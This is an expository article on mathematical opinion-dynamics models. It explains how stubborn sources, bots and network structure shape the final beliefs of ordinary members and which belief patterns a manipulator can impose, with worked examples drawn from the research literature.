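# Does network structure protect ordinary members from opinion manipulation?

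## How beliefs are modelled on a network, and what resistance means

Opinion dynamics is the study of how beliefs change as people hear from one another. It has roots in the social psychology of the 1950s and the statistics of the 1970s, and economists, physicists and control engineers now work on it too. A model in this field combines a network, which shows who hears whom, with a rule for how each member updates its belief based on what it hears. The literature calls each member an agent, whether it is a person or a program. A belief is usually a number, such as the probability that an agent gives to some claim.

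Manipulation arises when some agents influence others but listen to nobody. Examples include an automated account that repeats one message and a celebrity who never reads the replies. Salami, Ying and Sayed (2018) concluded in *Belief Control Strategies for Interactions over Weakly-Connected Graphs* that ordinary members' links to one another help them resist manipulation, "but only to a certain degree". The significance of this result depends on the model behind it and on what "resist" means.

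### The averaging rule

The network is modelled as a graph of agents joined by directed links. A link from one agent to another means that the second hears the first's belief, but the first may not hear the second's. Each link has an influence weight, which is the fraction of the listener's updated belief that comes from that contact. An agent may also give some weight to its own belief. The weights an agent assigns add up to one, so trusting one contact more means trusting another contact, or itself, less.

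Under the averaging rule, every agent replaces its belief in each round with the weighted average of its contacts' current beliefs, its own included if it gives itself any weight. Write $x_j$ for the belief of agent $j$ and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. Then

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t).$$

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the rule to the social psychologist John French, who in 1956 described agents that give equal weight to their own opinion and to the opinion of everyone they hear. French wanted to measure social power, a person's ability to steer the group. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot allowed arbitrary weights. He was studying how a panel of experts, each with a private probability estimate, could reach a joint estimate when perhaps none of them knows what the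 whole panel thinks. Economists usually call the rule the DeGroot model.

Three agents are enough to see it work. In an example of French's version from the tutorial, agents 1 and 3 both exchange views with agent 2 but never hear each other. Agent 1 therefore splits its weight equally between itself and agent 2, agent 3 does likewise, and agent 2 gives a third to each of the three. Suppose they start with beliefs of 1, 0.4 and 0.1. After one round:

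- Agent 1 holds ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.70
- Agent 2 holds ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.50
- Agent 3 holds ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25

After another round, the agents' beliefs are 0.60, 0.48 and 0.375, and if they continue, all three settle at about 0.49. Agent 1's initial view has influenced agent 3, although the two never spoke.

Golub and Jackson (2010) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* why the beliefs converge. As long as influence can travel from any agent to any other, some agent with the lowest belief must hear someone with a higher one, and some agent with the highest belief must hear someone with a lower one, so the gap between the extremes shrinks over time. The exceptions are periodic networks, where beliefs can cycle indefinitely. For example, two agents who each fully adopt the other's belief will swap beliefs forever, unless at least one of them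 gives some weight to its own.

There is a decent argument for this model of behaviour in the first round. If everyone starts with an independent noisy estimate of some quantity, with normally distributed errors, then weighting each estimate by its precision is the correct way to combine them under probability theory. From the next round on, the estimates are no longer independent, but the agents still treat them as if they were, so they count the same information again each time it reaches them by another route. The weights also never change. Golub and Jackson treat this as a simplification, and it is a large one for the study of manipulation, since a person who noticed that some account never changes its opinion might start to discount it.

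### One-way links

A graph is strongly connected when one can get from any agent to any other by following the links in the direction of influence. The three agents above form such a graph. If a would-be manipulator in this graph follows the averaging rule, the manipulator's belief moves along with everyone else's.

Influence on social media often runs in only one direction. Salami, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, give the example of a celebrity on Twitter who has many followers and pays no attention to most of them. They call a network weakly connected if some parts of it influence others without being influenced in return. (Graph theory textbooks use the term more loosely, for any network that is connected when the direction of its links is ignored.) In their model, a sending group is a set of mutually connected agents that influences others but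 is not influenced by anyone outside it. A receiving agent is influenced by a sending group, directly or through others, and has no influence on that group.

The definition is stricter than the celebrity example suggests. Take a singer with a million followers who follows three friends. If the friends follow only her and one another, the four of them are a sending group. If one friend also follows a fan, the fan can influence the singer through that friend, so the fan belongs to the group too, as do any other followers the fan listens to. That one link is enough, in theory, to end the singer's immunity. If the weight on it is tiny, her beliefs will drift very slowly, and one can treat her as immovable during a short campaign. This doesn't hold over a very long run, because the fans' initial beliefs would have some weight in the eventual consensus. The influence vector, a list with one weight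 per agent, records how much.

The smallest possible sending group is one agent that gives weight 1 to itself, so its belief never responds to anyone else's. Such an agent is a fixed source, which papers also call a stubborn agent, a zealot or a bot.

Every network has at least one group whose members hear nobody outside it. In a strongly connected network, that group is the entire membership. Proskurnikov and Tempo use this fact to state when averaging ends in agreement. If there is exactly one such group, and its members do not keep swapping beliefs forever, everyone in the network ends up with the belief that group settles on. If there are two, they generally disagree because neither hears the other, and agents who hear both settle somewhere in between. This condition depends only on who hears whom, not on the size of the weights. A single fixed source that reaches everybody, even faintly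 and through many intermediaries, therefore eventually brings everyone to its own belief.

### Agents who also observe

Under the averaging rule no fresh information arrives after the start. The agents only pass round what they began with, whereas people can also look out of the window. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, put this into the model. In every round each agent makes a private observation, revises its own belief by Bayes' rule (the formula from probability theory for updating on evidence), and then averages the result with what its contacts believe. Call this the observe-then-average rule. With $B_i$ for the belief that agent $i$ holds after its own observation, the new belief is

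$$w_{ii}\,B_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, x_j.$$

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5 and then sees dry ground, which occurs on 80% of sunny days and 20% of rainy ones. Bayes' rule lowers its belief in rain to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. The agent then averages this belief equally with that of a contact who is certain of rain, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. It is now more confident of rain than before, despite having seen evidence against it. Salami and colleagues (2018) likewise describe agents who observe sunny conditions but can come to believe that it is raining.

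The rule has two versions. In Jadbabaie and colleagues' version, each agent averages in its contacts' beliefs from the previous round. Salami and colleagues instead use the contacts' beliefs after the contacts have updated them with their own new observations, and prefer this version for its performance and stability. Without observations, both versions become the averaging rule.

Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that, in a strongly connected graph, observation leads every agent to assign probability 1 to the truth, provided that each keeps some weight on its own observations, at least one initially gives the truth some probability, and no falsehood looks the same as the truth to everybody. This holds even if the most persuasive agents are the worst informed.

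The result breaks when influence runs only one way, as they show with two agents. Agent 1's observations fully reveal the truth. Agent 2's observations carry no information and it cannot hear agent 1, so its belief never changes. Agent 1, however, gives some weight to agent 2's belief. For example, if that weight is 0.2 and agent 2 is evenly split between the truth and the one alternative, then in every round agent 1's own evidence takes its belief in the falsehood to zero and the averaging puts back 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Agent 1's belief in the falsehood therefore stays at 0.1. If it had ignored agent 2, a single observation would have been enough for it to learn the truth.

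An agent with weaker evidence can fare much worse. The 2016 paper by Salami and colleagues gives an example in which agents 1 and 2 listen to nobody and each settles on a different answer. Agent 3 gives a weight of 0.1 to agent 1, 0.2 to agent 2 and 0.7 to itself. If agent 3's own observations fit all the possible answers equally well, Bayes' rule leaves its belief unchanged, and only the averaging has any effect. In the long run, agent 3 puts a probability of one third (0.1/0.3) on agent 1's answer and two thirds (0.2/0.3) on agent 2's. The weight agent 3 gives itself, though the largest of the three, slows this change but does not affect the final probabilities.

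### Four meanings of resistance

Is agent 3 resistant, then? It holds out longer than it would with less weight on itself, and it ends up in the same place. One could answer either way, because "resistance" can mean at least four things:

- A small share. The share is the fraction of a receiving agent's final belief that is traceable to a given source. Agent 1's share in agent 3 is one third.
- A limited set of attainable belief patterns. A belief pattern is the list of final beliefs of all the receiving agents, and it is attainable if some choice of weights on the sources produces it.
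- Delay, the number of rounds that pass before beliefs come close to where they are heading.
- Limited reach. Reach is how many agents, or how far from the source, beliefs move by more than a stated tolerance.

A network may have one of these without another, and two lines are enough to show it. Let S be a fixed source that holds 1 and T a fixed source that holds 0. Agents A and B both start at 0 and update as follows:

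- A's next belief = 0.99 × A + 0.01 × S
- B's next belief = 0.1 × A + 0.9 × T

A's belief ends at 1. A hears no source other than S, so S fully determines its final belief, and in that sense A has no resistance. But A takes 69 rounds to get halfway, and after 30 rounds its belief is only 0.26. If S is campaigning for a vote a month away and the agents update once a day, that delay matters much more to A than where its belief ends up in the long run.

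B ends at 0.1 because S's share at B is a tenth. Without S, both agents would have stayed at 0, so with a tolerance of 0.2, S's reach is one agent out of two. A ends at 1 if it gives S any weight at all, so a belief pattern with A at 0.5 is unattainable. This would frustrate a manipulator who wanted A undecided, but it does not protect A from being moved to 1.

Golub and Jackson make a similar distinction when they ask whether a crowd finds the truth. They find that how fast its members come to agree is unrelated to whether the belief they agree on is accurate, though the speed still matters for judging when the long-run result is relevant.

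In 2018, Salami and colleagues asked whether sources could bring the receiving agents to any pattern of final beliefs the sources chose. They held the weights among the receivers fixed and let the receivers' division of trust among the sources vary. The receivers set that division themselves, but they argue that a manipulator can influence it because advertising and reputation can shift trust. The set of attainable patterns is large but not unlimited, partly because of the links among the receivers. In the simplest case, B hears only A and ends up with the same belief, so no campaign can leave the two in disagreement.

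Such a limit does not necessarily protect anybody. If a single fixed source reaches every receiving agent, the only attainable pattern is the one in which they all hold the source's belief. The set of attainable patterns is then as small as possible, yet the source gets the outcome it wants.

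## How a graph divides its members among fixed sources

A single fixed source that reaches everyone brings them all to its own belief. This is the extreme case of a general formula that gives each source's share in each receiving agent's belief.

### The share matrix

Salami and colleagues put all the influence weights in a table with one column per listener. Only two blocks of the table matter for the receiving agents. $T_{SR}$ holds the weights that receiving agents give to sources, with one row per source. $T_{RR}$ holds the weights they give to one another and to themselves.

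Write $s$ for the row of beliefs that the sources hold and $r$ for the row of final beliefs of the receiving agents. Final beliefs are those that another round of averaging leaves unchanged, so

$$r = s\,T_{SR} + r\,T_{RR}.$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = s\,W, \qquad W = T_{SR}\,(I - T_{RR})^{-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse, the counterpart of division. In the share matrix $W$, the entry in source A's row and agent x's column is A's share in x. Each column of $W$ adds up to one, so a receiving agent's final belief is a weighted average of the sources' beliefs, with no weight on its own initial view or those of its friends. If a source is a sending group with several members, they have all settled on the same belief, and the group's share is the sum of its members' entries.

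The inverse keeps track of influence that arrives through intermediaries. It equals the endless sum $I + T_{RR} + T_{RR}^2 + \dots$, so

$$W = T_{SR} + T_{SR}T_{RR} + T_{SR}T_{RR}^2 + \dots$$

The first term is what an agent hears directly from a source. The second is what reaches the agent through one intermediary (which may be the agent itself, a round earlier), and each later term adds another intermediary.

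A line of four agents is enough to try this out. Source A holds 1, next to it come agents x and y, and at the far end is source B, which holds 0. Agent x gives a weight of one half to A and one half to y, and agent y gives one half to x and one half to B. The final beliefs must satisfy x = ½ + ½y and y = ½x, so x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. In matrix form, with A and B as the rows of $W$ and x and y as its columns,

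$$T_{SR} = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix},\quad T_{RR} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{bmatrix},\quad (I - T_{RR})^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac43 & \tfrac23 \\ \tfrac23 & \tfrac43 \end{bmatrix},\quad W = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac23 & \tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{bmatrix}.$$

### Shares as the outcome of a random walk

Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, prove that these shares are also probabilities. A random walk starts at x and at each step moves to one of the current agent's contacts, chosen with the influence weights as probabilities. Each step goes from a listener to an agent it hears, against the flow of influence, and the walk stops when it reaches a source. A's share in x is the chance that the walk ends at A. That chance is ½ (for a direct step to A) plus ½ times the chance for a walk starting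 at y, which is the same equation that x's final belief satisfies.

On the line, a walker at x goes straight to A half the time. A quarter of the time it goes to y and then to B, and in the remaining quarter it goes to y and back to x, where the process starts over. The walker is therefore twice as likely to end at A as at B, which again gives two thirds for A. The entry 4/3 in the inverse matrix is the average number of times the walker is at x before stopping, counting the start.

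When listening is mutual and every agent weighs its contacts equally, Ghaderi and Srikant also treat the network as an electrical circuit. Each link is a resistor of the same size, each fixed source holds its point at a voltage equal to its belief, and every other agent's final belief is the voltage at its own point. Voltage falls evenly along a line, so with ten links between A and B, the nine agents in between end at 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1.

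In the circuit, only B's pull protects x from A. In the line of four, x sits next to A and ends at 2/3. If we add 97 ordinary agents between y and B, so that a hundred links separate the two sources, x is still next to A but ends at 0.99. The added agents don't protect x, whatever they believed at the start, and B is now too far away to pull x much.

But a few rival sources can keep a large population divided. In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions and repeatedly adopts the current opinion of a randomly chosen contact. An agent's chance of holding a given opinion follows the averaging rule, so the shares from the averaging model still apply. According to *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007), a small number of zealots (agents who never change their opinion) on both sides is enough to prevent consensus permanently. The paper also finds that the fraction of zealots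 needed to keep the margin between the camps below a given level shrinks as one over the square root of the population, so a population a hundred times larger needs only ten times as many zealots.

### Why a single source takes everyone

Removing B from the line of four leaves agent y with half its weight to reassign, either to x or to itself. The choice doesn't affect the outcome. $W$ now has only A's row, and each column must still add up to one, so A's share in both agents is 1 and both end at A's belief.

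Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, prove the same for every finite connected graph in which agents weigh their contacts equally. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, allow arbitrary weights. Earlier work had assumed that every ordinary agent gives the source some weight. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson show that it is enough for one ordinary agent to do so, as long as influence can travel from any ordinary agent to any other.

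The walk gives a simple proof that every agent's belief converges to the source's. After $t$ rounds, an agent's belief is the average of the initial beliefs at the places where a walk of $t$ steps from that agent might end, weighted by the probability of ending at each. The walker stays at the source once it gets there. Suppose there are $n$ receiving agents. From each of them, some path leads to the source in at most $n$ steps, and the walker follows that path with positive probability. Let $p$ be the smallest of these probabilities. The chance that the walker has not arrived is at most $1-p$ after $n$ steps and at most $(1-p)^k$ after $kn$ steps, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. All the weight therefore ends up on the source's belief.

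This argument depends on a finite graph, a path of positive weight from the source to everyone, pure averaging, no attachment to an initial view, and unlimited time.

A walker cannot reach a source without a path to it. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) treats agents that no source reaches as a separate network with its own dynamics. This works if they don't influence any of the reached agents. If they do, they contain a sending group that again competes with A for influence.

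Under pure averaging, an agent responds to every difference, however small. Amir and colleagues show that a source's reach becomes limited if agents tolerate small differences, a change discussed in a later section. Giving agents coarser information does not by itself limit a source's reach. Abrahamsson and colleagues also study agents who never see a contact's belief, only a yes-or-no action that the contact takes with a probability equal to its belief, and a source that always takes the same action still brings everyone to its side. Amir and colleagues point out that even one ordinary agent who mishears its contacts by a tiny amount can move the consensus to any other value.

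When an agent is attached to its initial view, the walk can also stop there, so the source's share falls below 1. The standard version is the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies to networks of language-model agents.

The finite graph and the unlimited time need more room, because dropping either of them brings the shape of the network back into play.

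### Graphs without end

In an infinite graph there may be no smallest probability $p$, and depending on the graph's shape, the walker may never arrive. A random walk on an infinite line or flat grid is recurrent, meaning it is certain to return to any given point eventually. On a grid with three or more dimensions, the walk has more room to move away, and there is a positive chance that it never returns.

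Mobilia, in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, studies a voter model with one zealot, an agent biased towards one of the two opinions. On a line or a two-dimensional grid, the zealot's opinion eventually prevails everywhere. In three dimensions, its influence falls in inverse proportion to distance. In one case Mobilia computes, with opinions scored −1 and 1 and a population that starts evenly split, an agent about three steps from the zealot ends with an average opinion of 0.034. The zealot in this case is still partly influenced by its neighbours. For a zealot that never changes its opinion, his formula gives about 0.1, which is still small.

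Even where capture is certain, it can be extremely slow. On the line, the gap between an agent and the zealot shrinks as one over the square root of time, and on the flat grid only as one over the logarithm of time. By Mobilia's approximation, an agent ten steps away on the flat grid needs about 10,000 units of time to close half the gap, and 10²⁰ to close nine tenths of it. A unit is roughly the time in which each agent updates once. The theorem implies that this agent has no protection, but its capture would take longer than anyone could observe.

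Real networks are finite, and a single source eventually wins over every agent in a finite cube, as it does in any other finite graph. Mobilia also estimates how long the zealot takes to win over a sizeable part of a finite grid. Restated for $N$ agents, the time grows as $N^2$ on a line, as $N \log N$ on a square and as $N$ in a cube. The zealot is therefore fastest in the cube, even though the infinite cube is the only one of the three infinite grids that resists. The infinite case shows whether influence spreads thin over an unlimited population, but it is a poor guide to how long a finite population resists.

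### Delay and bottlenecks

Real campaigns have limited time. Suppose again that A is the only source, that x gives A a weight of 0.01 and y a weight of 0.99, and that y copies x. Both x and y start at 0. The gap between x and A shrinks by 1% every two rounds, so it takes about 138 rounds to halve. If x gives A a weight of 0.5 instead, the gap halves in 2 rounds. In both cases, x and y eventually converge to 1.

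In a general network with one or more sources, the gap between current and final beliefs eventually shrinks by a fixed factor $\lambda$ per round. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of $T_{RR}$, and it corresponds to the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly. The time needed to approach the final beliefs is roughly proportional to $1/(1-\lambda)$, so convergence is slower when $\lambda$ is closer to 1. Control engineers work with a closely related matrix, the grounded Laplacian, which is the network's Laplacian matrix with the sources' rows and columns deleted. *On the Smallest Eigenvalue of Grounded Laplacian Matrices* (2014) explains that the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix determines the speed of convergence.

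The links among the receiving agents do not even affect the speed if every receiving agent has the same outside weight $c$, meaning the total weight it gives directly to sources. In that case, $\lambda = 1 - c$. *Robustness of Leader-Follower Networked Dynamical Systems* (2016) contains the engineers' version of this result, for followers who each hear the same number of leaders. A lone agent that gives a source a weight of 0.01 takes 69 rounds to get halfway, and so does a whole network of agents with that outside weight, whether they form a ring, all talk to each other or never talk at all.

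Receivers' links matter for the speed when some agents hear the source much less than others do. Ghaderi and Srikant prove a bound for networks in which listening is mutual and agents weigh their contacts equally. For any group of receiving agents, $1-\lambda$ is at most the number of links leading out of the group divided by the sum of its members' numbers of contacts. For example, in a village of fifty people with ten contacts each and only two links to the outside, this fraction is 2/500, or 0.004. In the long run, the gap therefore cannot halve more often than about once in 173 rounds, even if everyone outside the village is already on the source's side. People who say that a close-knit community resists outside influence usually have this kind of bottleneck in mind.

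Compare some shapes with one source and a hundred receiving agents who weigh their contacts equally:

- If each receiver hears only the source, it adopts the source's belief after one round.
- If everybody hears everybody, each receiver's outside weight is 0.01 and the gap halves every 69 rounds.
- If the agents sit in a ring and each hears its two neighbours, the gap halves about every 1,430 rounds.

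In the second shape, a fully connected group, members agree almost at once when there is no source, however large the group is. Ghaderi and Srikant show that with a source, the time to reach the final beliefs grows in proportion to the group's size. The members therefore agree with one another long before they agree with the source, and then drift towards it together. An observer who surveyed them early on would find a firm consensus and might mistake it for resistance to the source.

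A larger population can also take longer to converge on a source's opinion. If each agent can have only a limited number of contacts, a single source can reach only that many followers directly. *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics* (2022) shows that, where links are mutual, the speed at which followers converge to a leader is at most that limit times the largest link weight, divided by the number of followers, so the maximum speed falls towards zero as the network grows.

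The same two links that keep a rumour out of the village for a few hundred rounds also delay a correction. The bottleneck therefore temporarily preserves whatever the villagers believed at the start, even if they were wrong.

### Agents who forget

*Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, August 2026) gives a different picture of a single bot. In its model, each agent says either yes or no in every round. An agent remembers only $M$ past statements from each contact, which may be old, and forms an impression of that contact equal to $c_1 + c_2 \times$ (the number of remembered yeses). Its chance of saying yes in the next round is the weighted average of its impressions. The constant $c_1$ is positive, so an agent always has some chance of saying yes, and $c_2 M$ is less than 1.

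If all agents share the same constants and there are no bots, everyone's chance of saying yes settles at

$$p^* = \frac{c_1}{1 - c_2 M}$$

on any network, with any weights and any pattern of delays. In the authors' simulations $c_1 = 0.05$, $c_2 = 0.1$ and $M = 5$, which gives $p^* = 0.1$.

They then add a bot that says yes with a fixed probability $\eta$. When $c_2$ is positive, the bot raises every agent's long-run chance of saying yes if and only if $\eta$ is greater than $p^*$. This threshold does not depend on the shape of the network. A bot with $\eta$ equal to $p^*$ changes nothing, since it behaves like an ordinary member who has already settled.

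With the constants above, an agent's long-run impression of a contact is half $p^*$ and half the contact's own chance of saying yes. In the random walk, each step to an ordinary contact therefore has a 50% chance of ending the walk there and returning $p^*$. So $p^*$ acts like a second source that every agent hears all the time, and every agent ends up at some mixture of $p^*$ and $\eta$, in proportions set by the network. Such a mixture lies above $p^*$ exactly when $\eta$ does.

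The proportions vary widely. In a simulated network of ten agents who each give the bot a weight of 0.2, a bot with $\eta = 0.8$ moves everyone from 0.1 to about 0.33. Under the averaging rule, the same bot would move them to 0.8. Singh and colleagues also derive formulas for a hub-and-spoke network, where every other agent hears only the central one. With the same constants, a bot that only the hub hears moves the hub to 0.33 and the spokes to about 0.22. If the spokes also give the bot a weight of 0.2, they reach 0.33.

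They prove the threshold only for agents with identical constants. When they let the constants differ, the agents settled at different levels, between 0.32 and 0.45, and a bot with $\eta = 0.5$ and a weight of 0.2 raised those levels by 0.04 to 0.07.

Because this model has a baseline to return to, it makes sense to ask when several bots cancel out. Write $b_{ik}$ for the weight that agent $i$ gives to bot $k$, and $\eta_k$ for that bot's probability of saying yes. The bots leave the network's final beliefs untouched if and only if

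$$\sum_k b_{ik}\,(\eta_k - p^*) = 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

At least one bot must therefore be above $p^*$ and at least one below it. With two bots, every agent who hears one must also hear the other, and the ratio must be the same for all such agents. Singh and colleagues suggest using this result to neutralise an influence campaign with counter-bots.

The recipe is hard to follow when the baseline is close to 0 or 1. With $p^* = 0.1$, a bot that says yes 80% of the time is 0.7 above the baseline, while a counter-bot can be at most 0.1 below it. The counter-bot therefore needs more than seven times the original bot's weight with every agent who hears the original. Each agent's weights add up to one, so this is impossible for any agent that gives the original bot a weight of one eighth or more. In the simulated network, every agent who hears the original bot gives it a weight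 of one fifth.

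## Which patterns of belief sources can impose

When all the weights are known, the share matrix gives the final beliefs. A manipulator instead starts with the beliefs it wants people to end up with and needs weights that produce them.

Engineers studied this problem first. In *Higher Dimensional Consensus*, Khan, Kar and Moura (2009) considered networks in which a few devices, called anchors, hold a fixed value, such as a position read from GPS, while the other devices repeatedly take a weighted combination of the values they receive. The designer looks for weights that bring the other devices to chosen values. Khan and colleagues pointed out that an exact solution may not exist, because most pairs of devices have no link. In 2018, Salami and colleagues asked the same question about beliefs and found an exact test for which patterns sources can impose.

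### The attainability theorem

Suppose each of several sending groups has become certain of a different answer to some question. The probability that a receiving agent eventually assigns to a group's answer then equals that group's share in the agent. Let $q_k(s)$ be the probability that a manipulator wants agent $k$ to assign to group $s$'s answer, and let $t_{\ell k}$ be the weight that agent $k$ gives to receiving agent $\ell$, which may be $k$ itself.

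Salami and colleagues hold all the weights $t_{\ell k}$ fixed, so each agent's outside weight is fixed too. A campaign can change only how an agent divides that weight among the groups it hears.

Group $s$ gives its own answer a probability of 1 and the other groups give it 0. For the pattern to last through another round of averaging, $q_k(s)$ must equal the weight that $k$ gives to group $s$ plus whatever reaches $k$ through other receiving agents. The weight that $k$ has to give to group $s$ is therefore

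$$v_k(s) = q_k(s) - \sum_\ell t_{\ell k}\, q_\ell(s).$$

This gives the theorem that a pattern is attainable if and only if, for every receiving agent $k$, $v_k(s)$ is positive for each group that $k$ hears and zero for each group that it does not hear. If the pattern is attainable, the weights that produce it must equal these numbers, and a weight is positive where there is a link and zero where there is none. Conversely, if the numbers meet this condition, the agents can use them as weights, and their beliefs then converge to the pattern from any starting point. Each agent's weights still add up to one, because its desired probabilities add up to one, as do each contact's, so the numbers $v_k(s)$ add up to $k$'s outside weight.

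If agent $k$ listens to several members of the same group, only the total weight $k$ places on the group matters, because its members all end up with the same belief. So a campaign that moves someone's trust from a celebrity to the celebrity's closest friend has no long-run effect if both are in the same sending group.

### Three receiving agents and two groups

Salami and colleagues illustrate the theorem with eight agents. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form one sending group, agents 4 and 5 form another, and agents 6, 7 and 8 receive. Each of the three receiving agents hears both groups. They divide their trust as follows:

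| Listener | Weight on 6 | Weight on 7 | Weight on 8 | Outside weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Agent 7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Agent 8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a manipulator wants agents 6, 7 and 8 to believe the first group's answer with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75. For agent 7, the three receiving agents contribute 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.53. The first group must supply the other 0.17, so agent 7 gives that group a weight of 0.17 and the second group the remaining 0.13 of its outside weight. The same calculation gives weights of 0.495 and 0.105 for agent 6, and 0.305 and 0.095 for agent 8. (Salami and colleagues print 0.195 instead of 0.095, which would bring agent 8's weights to 1.1.) All six weights are positive, so the manipulator can impose this pattern.

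If the manipulator instead wants 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, the receiving agents would contribute 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34 to agent 7, which exceeds its target of 0.2. Agent 7 would have to give the first group a weight of −0.14. Agents 6 and 8 meet the condition, but one failure makes the whole pattern unattainable.

A negative weight would mean that agent 7 moves away from whatever the first group believes. Some people react this way to a source they dislike, but the averaging rule doesn't allow negative weights. Khan and colleagues' devices can combine values with any weights, so a network of sensors could reach this pattern. The impossibility therefore depends on the assumption that hearing a source never pushes anyone away from it.

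The manipulator can drive agents 6 and 7 furthest apart when agent 6 gives all its outside weight to the first group and agents 7 and 8 give all of theirs to the second. Agents 6, 7 and 8 then end up at about 0.84, 0.39 and 0.32. The gap of 0.45 between agents 6 and 7 is substantial, but the failed pattern required 0.6.

A source that changes its message while trust stays fixed has far less control over individuals than one that changes trust. Khan and colleagues prove that when the weights are fixed and there are fewer anchors than other devices, the reachable patterns have at most as many dimensions as there are anchors. For example, with the weights that produced 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, agent 8 will always end up exactly halfway between agents 6 and 7, whatever numbers the two groups advocate on another topic.

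### How far an agent can be from its contacts

The theorem has a simple consequence. Let $c_k$ be agent $k$'s outside weight and $m_k(s)$ the average probability that its receiving contacts give to answer $s$, with their weights rescaled to add up to one. If agent $k$ gives weight to itself, it counts as one of its own contacts here. Let $a_k(s)$ be the fraction of the outside weight that goes to group $s$. Then

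$$q_k(s) - m_k(s) = c_k\,\bigl(a_k(s) - m_k(s)\bigr).$$

Since $a_k(s)$ and $m_k(s)$ both lie between 0 and 1, an agent's belief can differ from its contacts' average by at most the agent's outside weight. An agent that gives sources 5% of its trust ends up within 0.05 of the average belief of the people it listens to, itself included.

The exact limits are usually tighter. An agent with outside weight $c_k$ whose contacts average $m_k(s)$ can be at most $c_k m_k(s)$ below that average and at most $c_k(1-m_k(s))$ above it. In the failed pattern, agent 7 has an outside weight of 0.3 and its contacts average 0.486, so it can be at most 0.146 below them. The manipulator wanted it 0.286 below them, which exceeds the limit by the missing 0.14.

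The limit is looser for agents who give weight to their own current beliefs. Suppose someone gives 0.9 to their own belief, 0.05 to a friend and 0.05 to a source. They must end up within 0.05 of the weighted average of themselves and the friend, but that average is mostly their own belief. In the long run, only the ratio between the friend's weight and the source's weight matters. These weights are equal, so the source can open a gap of up to 0.5 between the two friends. The weight on their own belief slows the source's influence but does not help the friends stay in agreement. In general, an agent can end up no further from the weighted average of its other contacts than its outside weight divided by the weight it does not give to itself.

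The limit applies only to people who listen to one another, and small differences can add up along a chain. In the previous section's line of nine agents between two sources, the seven middle agents hear no source and exactly match the average of their contacts, but the agents at the two ends finish with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1.

### One belief for everyone

Suppose the manipulator wants every receiving agent to hold the same belief, for example 0.2 on the first group's answer and 0.8 on the second's. The contacts' average is then the same as the target, and the formula for the required weight shrinks to

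$$v_k(s) = c_k\, q(s).$$

Each agent has to divide its outside weight among the groups in the same proportions as the target. In the eight-agent network, agent 6 gives the two groups 0.12 and 0.48, agent 7 gives 0.06 and 0.24, and agent 8 gives 0.08 and 0.32. Salami and colleagues check that all three end up at 0.2 and 0.8.

An agent with no outside weight satisfies this condition automatically, since all its required weights are zero. Any other agent needs a positive weight on every group whose answer has a positive probability in the target. This gives Salami and colleagues their lemma. A uniform belief is attainable only if each receiving agent hears either all the sending groups or none of them. (The lemma assumes that the target gives every group's answer some probability. If the manipulator wants total conviction, the agents must stop giving any weight to the other groups.)

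In Salami and colleagues' second example, agent 8 breaks this condition. It now gives a weight of 0.1 to agent 6, 0.6 to agent 7 and 0.3 to the first group, and does not hear the second group. Bringing everyone to a belief of 0.8 in the first group's answer would require agent 8 to give the second group a weight of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is impossible without a link. However, the manipulator can bring agents 6, 7 and 8 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, because agents 6 and 7 then give agent 8 the required belief of 0.2 in the second group's answer: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.2.

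This is a coincidence. When agents 6 and 7 are at 0.8 and 0.7, agent 8 must be at 0.8, because it can give its outside weight to only one group. An agent has one fewer free choice than the number of groups it hears, so each missing link to a source removes a choice and some of the patterns the manipulator could otherwise produce.

Agent 8 is the only one of the three that cannot hear the second group, and it ends up closer to the first group's answer than the agents it mostly listens to are. The lemma fails here because agent 8's one-sided sources keep it from agreeing with agent 7, but that disagreement does not protect it from the first group's influence.

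### When the receivers' own weights can change

The theorem takes the weights among the receiving agents as given. Salami and colleagues also consider a manipulator who can influence these weights. They keep the links fixed and require every link between receiving agents to have a positive weight, so that the network stays connected. They then check whether the belief the manipulator wants each agent to hold is a weighted average of the beliefs of everyone that agent hears, including the sources. The answer depends on how many of the sending groups the agent hears.

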